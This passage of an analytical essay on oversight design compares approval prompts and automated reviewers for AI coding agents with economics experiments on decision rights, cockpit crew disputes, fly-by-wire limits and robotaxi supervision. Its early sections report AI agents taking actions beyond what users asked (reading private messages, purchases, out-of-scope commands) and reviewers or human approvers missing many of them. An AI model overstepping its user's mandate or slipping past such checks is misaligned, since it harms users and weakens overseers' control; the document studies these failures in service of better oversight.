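These figures don't count harmless commands that the reviewer wrongly blocked. A reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic's earlier engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks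 every action carefully. The better design therefore depends on how carefully operators actually check, and the testers did not check carefully.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since developers get more work out of an agent that doesn't wait for them. Willison (2026), a software developer who discussed the trial in a blog post of the same title, agreed that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode also stops malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewers of three coding agents, including Claude Code. All three often approved actions outside the intended scope of the task, mostly where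 the user's request had not stated the limits.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. How closely the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents depended on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. A developer whose company's database is at stake might read a prompt that a tester would skip. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for a real workplace.

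### Fewer prompts or better ones

Frequent prompts may cause inattention. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a person's attention as limited. Someone who is tired by the three-hundredth routine approval keeps clicking, so a system that asks about everything may let through an action the same person would have caught if asked only five times.

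Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Part of the decline may also be a selection effect, since testers who click without reading get through more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes much of the problem to poorly designed interfaces. An approver has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee side effects, and current tools give little help with these tasks.

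People can review a whole plan instead of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends checkpoints and batch review because people can't approve every action in a long task. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. They probably think harder about plans, but most prompts concern harmless commands, and a developer may reject a plan because it's a clumsy way to do the job. A fair comparison would put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a prompt, and count how often people notice it in each.

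Better approval prompts are another option. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless to anyone who didn't know the earlier steps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved both the auditor and sending files, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

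With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe actions. A prompt with the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced this to 33%. A third layout with the same facts, but with their combined effect stated in one place, reduced it to 24%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, since the uncertainty ranged from the third layout being about 20 points better to 4 points worse. The added information made the larger difference, but people also took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds for the third layout and 16 for the conventional prompt. If a retailer measured its operators' accuracy under a 15-second limit, the results would therefore reflect the limit more than the operators' ability.

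In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three oversight designs. In the study, 113 people without a software background each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The first group had to approve every action. For the second, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

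Fewer prompts did not help here. People who saw all 18 prompts blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, and people who saw only ten blocked 54%. The automated reviewer had picked out every action that went too far, but the people who saw its ten prompts still approved nearly half of those actions. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals may have been sensible, since 88% of the people who saw all 18 prompts let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't requested the call but might well have wanted it.

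| Experiment and oversight design | Unsafe or unrequested actions among those shown | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary prompts | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues: conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues: combined effect stated | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan: approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Yan: automated reviewer, then a person | 7 of 10 | 54% |
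| Yan: the user's own rules, then a person | Depended on the rules | 40% |

The experiments used different actions and people, so the table can't show what caused the differences in results. Still, people did much worse in the one trial where dangerous actions were rare, as they are in most workplaces.

Approval is also less likely to be worth paying for when mistakes are rare. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is a serious mistake, and an operator spends five seconds on each approval and catches 13.6% of the mistakes. These figures are made up, except for the 13.6%, which comes from the testers. The retailer then pays for about 7,350 approvals, or ten hours of work, for each mistake caught. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is about $200, more than the price of most kettles. A retailer interested only in efficiency would drop the approval step for kettles and keep it for expensive goods. If it kept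 the step for kettles too, a researcher would have to look for another reason, such as liability or a manager's wish to have someone to hold responsible.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Many more experiments have compared people working with AI to people or AI working alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents for nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could combine tests scored on different scales. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

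People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse, by 0.35, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever performed better. The second comparison is more useful to a deployer considering whether to let an agent run by itself, because it needs to know what the person adds to the AI.

The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which covered 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar gain of 0.64 and a smaller loss of 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combinations of people and AI in the 2024 analysis gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the combinations showed losses in decision tasks but gains in creating content, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

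Approving an action is a decision task, and AI keeps getting stronger, so both patterns suggest that human approval will often lower average performance. There is less evidence on this point than the number of papers suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 analysis came with a measure of the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments. The meta-analysis compares the combination with whichever of the two did better alone, but a deployer has to choose a design before it knows which that will be.

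A deployer may also care more about rare disasters than average performance. An operator who makes a thousand refund decisions slightly worse but stops one $50,000 payment may be worth having. Most of these experiments score performance on ordinary tasks, so they can't show whether people would stop such a payment. Anthropic's trial addresses this more directly, and people did badly in it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The finding favours sending operators the disputes an agent can't resolve over having them re-check everything it does.

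Oversight can also make up for a person's own weaknesses. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves on web pages with manipulative designs and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

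### What people pay to keep a decision

An approval step that catches little could still survive if someone values being the one who decides. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this in *The Lure of Authority* with a game in which a principal could keep the authority to make a decision or delegate it to a human agent. Principals often kept authority when they would have earned more by delegating. People with authority also worked harder than was profitable for them, and many subordinates worked less than was profitable, which made the failure to delegate more costly.

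A principal might keep a decision out of doubt that the agent will work hard, or out of dislike of risk, without valuing authority at all. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to rule out these reasons. The person with the decision right chose between two versions of a project and then chose how much effort to put in, which set the project's chance of success. The procedure had three steps:

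1. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which the principal would be willing to delegate. At exactly that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive.
2. The researchers turned each option into a gamble with known odds and payoffs. One gamble came from the principal's own choices and the other from the agent's.
3. In a separate task that did not mention delegation, the principal put a cash value on each gamble.

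If principals cared only about money, the two gambles should have had the same cash value to them. Suppose a principal valued the gamble from keeping the decision at $60 and the gamble from delegating it at $70. The principal had been indifferent between the two options when keeping the decision included the right to decide, so that right must have been worth $10. This example matches the average result, in which the delegation gambles were worth 16.7% more than the gambles from keeping the decision.

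Most participants placed a positive value on the right to decide, and the result held across ten versions of the game. The value grew with the stakes, so it would not become negligible in a large business decision. A preference of this size would easily outweigh the gain from delegating in the earlier worked example, where putting the worker in charge earned the employer at most about 3% extra when α was 0.8.

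The laboratory figure may not carry over to a firm. Principals in the experiment paid with their own earnings, but managers pay largely with the owners' money, which may make them willing to give up more for control. Dessein and Holden (2021) read these experiments as pointing to an agency problem in organisational design, where the people who allocate decisions may serve their own interests at the organisation's expense. Competition and budget reviews would discourage this. Firms also make many decisions in groups. In a later experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly placed little or no intrinsic value on decision rights, while teams with internal conflict placed a very high value on them.

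Bartling and colleagues offer only an anecdote about real firms. In 1998 the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham planned what would have been the largest merger ever, but their top executives could not agree on who would make which decisions. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. Executives fighting over their own jobs may have wanted money and status as well as control, so the case is only suggestive.

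It is also unclear whether people in these experiments wanted power over others. The doctoral thesis *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023) found that people who valued decision rights more also tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination. Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued the right more when their interests were closer to the agent's, so they don't seem to have valued it for the pleasure of overruling an opponent. Wanting to run one's own affairs is a different motive from wanting the power over workers that labour process theory describes, even if both make a manager reluctant to delegate.

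Workers presumably value making decisions too. Aghion and Tirole point out that employers can pay workers less when they delegate decisions to them, and Bartling and colleagues add that this saving should be larger if workers value the right to decide for its own sake. A general wish for control therefore can't by itself explain why managers, rather than operators, end up with the decision. The explanation also needs bargaining power, or some reason why managers value the decision more.

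### What control can cost

Controlling people may reduce the effort they make. In a 2006 experiment, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave 120 points to each participant playing a worker. A worker could give any number of these points to a boss, who received two for each point given. In one version, the boss could first require the worker to give at least ten. Workers gave an average of 23 points when the boss left the choice to them and 17.5 when the boss set the minimum. The minimum stopped selfish workers from giving nothing, but many others gave less than they would have without it and said they took the rule as a sign of distrust.

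About seven in ten bosses set no minimum. Those who did tended to expect little from their workers, so they may have misjudged which choice would earn them more, rather than wanting control for its own sake. Later replications by other researchers also found workers who reacted badly to control, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The experiment therefore shows that control can backfire, but not that it usually does.

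In a study published in 2012, the management researcher Ethan Bernstein found a similar problem at a large mobile-phone factory in southern China. Students who took jobs on the production lines learned that workers had found faster ways to do their tasks, but hid them and returned to the official methods when managers came near. Bernstein then had curtains hung around a few of the lines so that managers could no longer watch closely. Output on those lines rose by 10–15%.

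The managers had kept the factory floor open to view because they believed it helped production, and they did not know it was hurting production. An outsider might have mistaken the open floor for evidence of a wish for control. Workers who hide their best methods from a supervisor make supervision look harmless, since the supervisor never sees the faster work. This evidence comes from one factory, and the curtains may have helped by drawing each team closer together as well as by blocking the view.

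Monitoring software could have the same effect on refund operators. An experienced operator may know that one supplier's kettles always leak and approve those refunds without asking for photographs. If a dashboard flags every departure from the script, the operator may ask for the photographs anyway, and the retailer would never find out that the step was unnecessary.

### Keeping a say over an AI

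People also give up performance to keep control over an AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared three kinds of AI help in negotiations among several people: an adviser, a coach, and a delegate that acts for the user. People's preferences did not match how well they performed with each. Those who preferred the adviser mostly wrote that they wanted to stay in control, and they accepted more mental effort in return. The evidence on motives comes from these written reasons. Some participants distrusted AI, which is a belief about its performance rather than a wish for control.

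*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey on AI in everyday life and work, found that some of the value people placed on doing things themselves came from the activity itself. Someone may enjoy writing a letter or learn from it, whatever the quality of the result. This is a weak motive for approval steps, because few people enjoy tasks like approving refunds.

The standing rules in Yan's experiment show how people can keep the power to refuse an action without using it much. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four types of action. When the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the user's request, they approved two-thirds of them. Even for access to private information, where "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary one, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They couldn't know this in advance,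 so "ask" was a reasonable choice. But they blocked fewer unrequested actions than the other two groups and felt just as much in control.

A manager could make the same mistake on a larger scale. An approval step may reassure the people who require it even if the operators who carry it out stop almost no errors. Nobody will notice unless the company tests the step with planted errors.

### Why neither set of experiments settles a firm's motive

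The approval experiments put people in the operator's position, while the experiments on decision rights put them in the boss's. Together, they show that approval can be ineffective and that people sometimes pay to keep the right to decide. These findings don't establish that firms keep ineffective approval steps because managers want control.

The same wish for control could lead a manager to keep an approval step or to remove it. A manager who personally approves large refunds may keep the step to stay involved, while one whose operators could hold up refunds may prefer an automated reviewer that follows head office's rules. Researchers therefore first have to work out who gains the power to decide under each design.

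None of these experiments observed a firm making that choice. Anthropic did make auto mode the default after its trial, but as a vendor setting a default that its customers could change. A retailer could produce better evidence by measuring how many planted errors each design catches and what each design costs, then showing its managers the results and letting them choose. It would tell half the managers that they would write the automated reviewer's rules, and the other half that the operators would. If managers accepted a worse reviewer only when they were to write its rules, and had no reason to think the operators would write them badly, the most likely explanation would be a wish for control.

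## Case histories from transport: cockpit crews and driverless cars

Airliners, and driverless cars in California, need a regulator's approval before they carry paying passengers. Manufacturers, employers and unions have therefore had to argue about oversight in public, and hearings, arbitration rulings and permit decisions record the reasons they gave. But people who want something from a safety regulator tend to talk about safety, though they may have other motives. These records are therefore more useful for the first three tests than for the fourth, which depends on private reasons.

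### The third seat in the cockpit

On many airliners designed before the 1980s, a flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and monitored the engines, fuel, and electrical and hydraulic systems on a separate panel. Removing the engineer left this monitoring to automatic systems and to pilots who already had other work.

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the dispute over crew size back half a century. In 1947 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, held hearings on whether large aircraft needed a third crew member. The pilots' and engineers' unions said they did, because traffic was heavier and aircraft more complicated. The manufacturers' and airlines' views on safety matched the aircraft they had to sell or fly. They disagreed with the unions, except for Lockheed, which had already designed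 its Constellation for a crew of three, and Eastern and TWA, which had committed themselves to the Constellation.

In 1948 the board required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The pilots' and flight engineers' unions then fought over who would get the job, and in 1961 a federal board sided with the pilots in a dispute at one airline. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over safety regulation, replaced the weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

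This approval set only a minimum, and pilots could still bargain for a third crew member. The 737 therefore allows an unusually good version of the second test, which asks whether the design differs where power differs and the technology is the same:

| Airline | Crew on the 737 | How the airline got there |
|---|---|---|
| United | Three | Arbitrators imposed it in 1970 for the length of the next union contract |
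| Aloha | Two | An arbitrator allowed it in 1971, citing light traffic and fair weather |
| Frontier | Three, then two | The airline followed United's example; its pilots accepted two in a 1976 contract |
| Wien | Three, then two | An arbitrator imposed three in 1973; the pilots struck in 1977 when the company cut the crew, and accepted two in 1979 |

The aircraft did not determine the size of the crew. Flying conditions explain some of the difference, since the arbitrator at Wien thought the airline's routes were more like United's than Aloha's. Experience may explain some of the later changes, because the arbitrators at United had expected that two pilots would eventually be enough. But bargaining strength also mattered, since Wien's pilots gave up the third seat only after a long strike and a presidential board's intervention.

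The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), now gives a different account of this history. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* states that Boeing required a crew of three on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. But according to the task force's chronology, the FAA certified the aircraft for a crew of two from the start. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* supports the chronology, stating that the design needed only two pilots and that union opposition forced United to carry a third until 1981.

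### What the 1981 task force found

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected and planned a walkout for March 2, 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement with the union averted the walkout and led to a task force, which President Reagan appointed three days later. Its chairman, John McLucas, had once run the FAA, and the other two members came from NASA and the Air Force. They had 120 days to decide whether two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the new jets that would follow it. The union's power got it a hearing only on safety, and the task force did not have to consider who would benefit from the saved wages.

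Supporters of a third crew member argued that two pilots often had as much work as they could handle, in situations that were common but hard to predict. They blamed heavy air traffic, unreliable automatic systems, and distractions such as messages from the airline and disturbances in the cabin. They also wanted a third person to watch for other aircraft and to help if a pilot fell ill. The manufacturers and airlines answered that automatic systems had reduced the work, and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others. Pilots who had flown in crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to crews of two did not.

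The task force collected 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
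| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from passengers and staff hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s. Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews, but more per hour. Judging by the ratio of the two rates, aircraft with three crew members made longer flights, averaging about 1.8 hours against 0.9 for those with two. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports.

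Other choices about which accidents to count changed the result. An FAA study had found fewer accidents with two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's own rules for excluding irrelevant accidents, it removed 50 more, and two-person crews then looked slightly worse, though not significantly. ALPA made three-person crews look better by adding propeller aircraft to the two-person group. Boeing claimed that two-person crews were safer, but McLucas and colleagues found that most of the accidents Boeing counted showed no sign that crew size had made a difference.

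Some evidence favoured the union. In voluntary reports of near misses involving crews of three, the third member saw the other aircraft first 37% of the time. This is about the share expected if all three looked equally hard, and it doesn't show how often two pilots alone would have missed the traffic. Crews of two also reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often. The task force gave this little weight because nobody had verified the reports and it had to infer the crew size in many of them.

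It concluded that the two groups had "statistically indistinguishable safety records" and that aircraft with two pilots were therefore "at least as safe". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because 74 crew-related accidents are too few to rule out a modest difference. In effect, the union had to prove that a third person made flying safer. If the manufacturers had instead had to prove that removing the engineer did no harm, the accident data would not have been enough either.

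The task force also relied on workload tests. The FAA and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had flown the DC-9-80 on a simulated airline schedule, with equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. ALPA complained that the analysis averaged the crew's workload, which could hide the dangerous peaks. The task force accepted some of the union's criticisms but thought no better method existed at the time. It found worse faults in ALPA's comparison, which counted many duties that crews perform before takeoff or after landing, when they have time for them.

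The ruling is fairly good evidence for the efficiency explanation, since airlines could save a salary without any measurable loss of safety. It also shifted control over crew size away from the union, which had used its contracts to keep a third person in some cockpits and now lost its main argument for doing so. Boeing had planned for either result by designing the 767 for a crew of two while preparing to equip the first ones for three. The task force recommended that the FAA add working airline pilots to its certification teams, which would have given pilots some say over the design in place of the extra seat.

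McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that either side was motivated solely by money. They argued that unnecessary wages could bankrupt an airline and leave its pilots without jobs, and that crashes would ruin the manufacturers. That is a reason to expect both sides to avoid extremes, but it is less convincing when the difference in risk is too small for anyone to detect, because the prospect of saving a salary or keeping a job might still sway either side.

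### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

Airbus and Boeing have also disagreed about how much authority the remaining pilots should have. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's control movements and send electrical signals to the parts that steer the aircraft. The computers can therefore block a command that would take it outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies safely.

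Airbus introduced such limits across the flight envelope with the A320 in 1988. Airbus (2023) lists protections against stalling, flying too fast, pitching or banking too steeply, and overloading the structure. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the sharpest climb the computers allow. These protections survive any single system failure, but several failures at once may disable some or all of them.

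Boeing's 777 warns the pilot instead. As the aircraft nears a limit, alarms sound and the controls become harder to move, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the limit. Aviation Today (1999) gives the example of a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead and wants to pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the normal load). On a 777 the pilot can do so, at the risk of damaging the aircraft.

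Airbus's accident figures do not show which design is safer. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Airbus, 2026) reports an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents among the latest aircraft with envelope protection, but that group includes the Boeing 777 and 787 as well as Airbus jets, which made 79% of the group's flights in 2025. The figures suggest that the newer generation of aircraft is safer, whichever kind of limit it has.

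Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 0.17 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) per million departures for the original A320 family and 0.16 for the 737-600 to 737-900. These 737s entered service about a decade after the A320, and they have conventional controls, so this isn't a comparison of the two kinds of fly-by-wire limit. Still, the similar rates give no reason to think that hard limits have made a large difference to overall safety.

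*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) describes flight tests that allow a more direct comparison. An ALPA committee practised emergency climbs away from the ground in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. Neither aircraft was clearly more capable in itself, but the pilots got more consistent results in the A330 and reached the target climb sooner, because they could simply pull the stick back as far as it would go.

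The evaluation pilots nevertheless preferred Boeing's limits. Rogers called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of an emergency the designers had not foreseen. This resembles the first test, except that workers rather than managers passed over the design that performed better in a trial. The pilots may have valued authority for its own sake, like the principals in Bartling and colleagues' experiment. They may also have been right that a planned test can't include emergencies nobody thought of.

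Rogers's best example of such an emergency is a landing in Warsaw in 1993. An A320 touched down and skidded on a film of water, with too little weight on its wheels for the software to detect the landing. The software therefore blocked the reverse thrust that would have slowed the plane, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. Airbus later changed the system but did not give pilots an override. The landing logic is separate from the flight envelope, so the accident is evidence against one locked function, not against hard limits in general.

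Rogers also mentions a crash that automatic limits might have prevented. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 with conventional controls hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, as the pilots tried to climb. Investigators calculated that if the crew had held the best climbing angle perfectly, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point of impact.

### Philosophy, training costs and control sticks

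Boeing (2000) defended its design on principle, stating that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority", but it also cited training costs. Most pilots had learned on conventional controls, so according to Boeing, airlines could train them for the 777 in 22 days, compared with 26 to 29 for a competing aircraft, and save $180,000 to $315,000 per aeroplane. These are a vendor's sales figures, but they show that Boeing had a commercial reason to keep controls that felt familiar, whatever it believed about pilots.

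The principle also had exceptions. Airlines could buy the 777 with engines set to less than their full thrust, and the crew could not get the rest even in an emergency. One airline limited its Airbus A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust per engine, although regulators had certified them for 23,500. Rogers thought airlines did this to save fuel and make engines last longer. Neither manufacturer's philosophy prevented managers from taking this option away from pilots to save money.

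Boeing went further with the 737 MAX. It added software called MCAS that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots could cut the system off with a pair of switches, but only if they recognised the problem in time. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had wanted to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed it. Boeing put low training costs ahead of pilot authority when the two conflicted.

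Airbus may have had a technical reason for hard limits. Its pilots steer with a small stick at their side, while Boeing's use a large wheel and column. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and the testing company Calspan suggesting that resistance that increases gradually works poorly on a small stick. Once Airbus had chosen the stick, it may have had no good way to build a soft limit.

The balance of power between airlines and pilots doesn't explain the difference between Airbus's and Boeing's designs. Delta and United both fly aircraft of both opposing designs, and ALPA represents the pilots at both airlines. A hard limit gives the final say to the manufacturer's engineers rather than the pilot's employer. It may help an airline by preventing damage, but the airline can't use it to make pilots work harder. Labour process theory is about employers and workers, so it explains little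 about a vendor that takes authority from its customers' staff.

Pilots still bear the responsibility. US rules make the pilot in command the final authority on the aircraft's operation, and Rogers questioned how that could be true if software could refuse a command. The pilot of a hard-limited aircraft is better off than the refund operator with eight seconds per case, since the limits rarely matter in normal flight. But when they do, the pilot would answer for a decision an engineer made years earlier.

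### From two pilots to one

ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) opposes two further crew reductions that passenger and cargo airlines are investigating. In one, called extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, so long flights would need fewer relief pilots. In the other, a single pilot would fly the whole way, perhaps with help from someone on the ground who could support several aircraft. This would replace some operator-in-the-loop oversight with a form of central monitoring.

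The union's arguments resemble those it made for a third crew member. On its campaign website, ALPA argues that the second pilot catches the first one's mistakes and can take over in a medical emergency. It also cites studies in which two pilots kept to the flight path better than one. Incapacitation is a more serious problem with a single pilot than in the two-pilot cockpit the task force considered in 1981, where the other pilot could still land the aircraft.

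NASA and the FAA have compared two-pilot crews with smaller ones. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the research aimed to measure what human pilots contribute, partly to identify automation that could eventually allow smaller crews. The findings can therefore support keeping the second pilot and also show engineers which tasks to automate.

In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that research had not adequately shown that, with current cockpits, one pilot could be as safe as two during cruise. That conclusion puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, whereas the 1981 task force had in practice put it on those who wanted to keep one. Because these accidents are rare, the side that has to prove its case will often lose, so the power to set the standard of proof can matter as much as the data.

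### Four ways to supervise a driverless vehicle

Companies often describe a vehicle as "driverless" when people still help it. The help can take several forms:

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens if the connection fails | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Sits in the vehicle and can brake or steer at once | The driver can still take over | One |
| Remote driver | Steers and brakes from elsewhere, using live video | The vehicle has to stop safely by itself | One at a time |
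| Remote assistant | Answers questions or suggests a path; the vehicle does the driving | The vehicle carries on or stops by itself | Often dozens |
| No human help | Nothing during the trip | There is no connection to lose | No limit |

A remote driver depends on a fast, reliable connection. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 24 feet during a quarter-second delay. A remote assistant can respond more slowly, because the software still steers and brakes. If a delivery van blocks a narrow street, for example, the car stops and sends an assistant camera images and a request to go round the van. The assistant answers or draws a path, and the software checks the suggestion against the car's sensors before moving.

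In Athey and colleagues' terms, the AI has authority and the worker advises. If the software does not recognise a hazard, the assistant can't help unless somebody happens to be watching that car, whereas a safety driver who is paying attention can.

Staffing figures depend heavily on which workers they include. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and its chief executive said cars were getting help 2–4% of the time. Both ratios could be right, because the first included staff other than remote assistants.

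Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American robotaxi operator. One of its executives told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants worked in the Philippines. The company later told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, and that about half were in the Philippines.

At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, a safety driver would cost $20 for each hour a car is on the road, while an assistant shared among 43 cars would cost about 47 cents per car, and less in a country with lower pay. An operator that trusts its software needs little other reason to move people out of the car. The move also weakens workers' power to interrupt the service. A safety driver can refuse to take a car out, but if a remote assistant refused to work, the company could send the cars' requests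 to another office.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo bases its case for operating without a person in the car on its crash record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix. Fortune reported the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

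An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes, though by a smaller margin and with a different measure. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that, across four cities combined, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police than human drivers did. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

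Such comparisons need considerable adjustment, because companies have to report minor bumps that a human driver might never mention. Researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes as duplicates, off-road events or incidents that weren't crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Other companies' safety is harder to judge. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. A company with a worse record could keep its mileage private, and then neither a regulator nor a union could calculate its crash rate from public data.

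Despite this record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". On November 5, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes repeated earlier incidents in work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune.

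The low crash rate and the ban are compatible. IIHS's data end in 2024, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. An average over mostly city driving is weak evidence of how a car will behave when it meets workers on a closed lane at high speed. A regulator also has good reason to act before someone dies, because one such crash could kill several people yet barely change a rate based on hundreds of millions of miles.

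Waymo then paused its freeway service across the country but kept its cars running on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. Safety problems had now halted the company's freeway rides twice that year.

This fits the third test, in which performance changes while power stays much the same. The DMV already had the right to change Waymo's permit, and used it when one kind of failure kept recurring. It did not require a person in each car. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, so the company can regain access to freeways by improving its software, without changing the oversight design.

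### The Teamsters' campaign for a human on board

The Teamsters union, which represents many truck and delivery drivers, wants laws that would keep a person in the vehicle. In 2023 it backed a California bill, AB 316, to require a trained human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The union openly gave both public safety and drivers' jobs as reasons. Driverless-vehicle companies and their trade association replied that the rule would hold back a technology that could prevent crashes caused by human error, and that the state would lose investment.

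The bill passed both houses by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, writing that existing law already gave the DMV enough authority over heavy autonomous vehicles. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, a year later. The vetoes left the decision with the DMV, which could change its rules as the technology improved. The bills would have given drivers a legal claim to the seat that no company could remove, even if its safety record were perfect.

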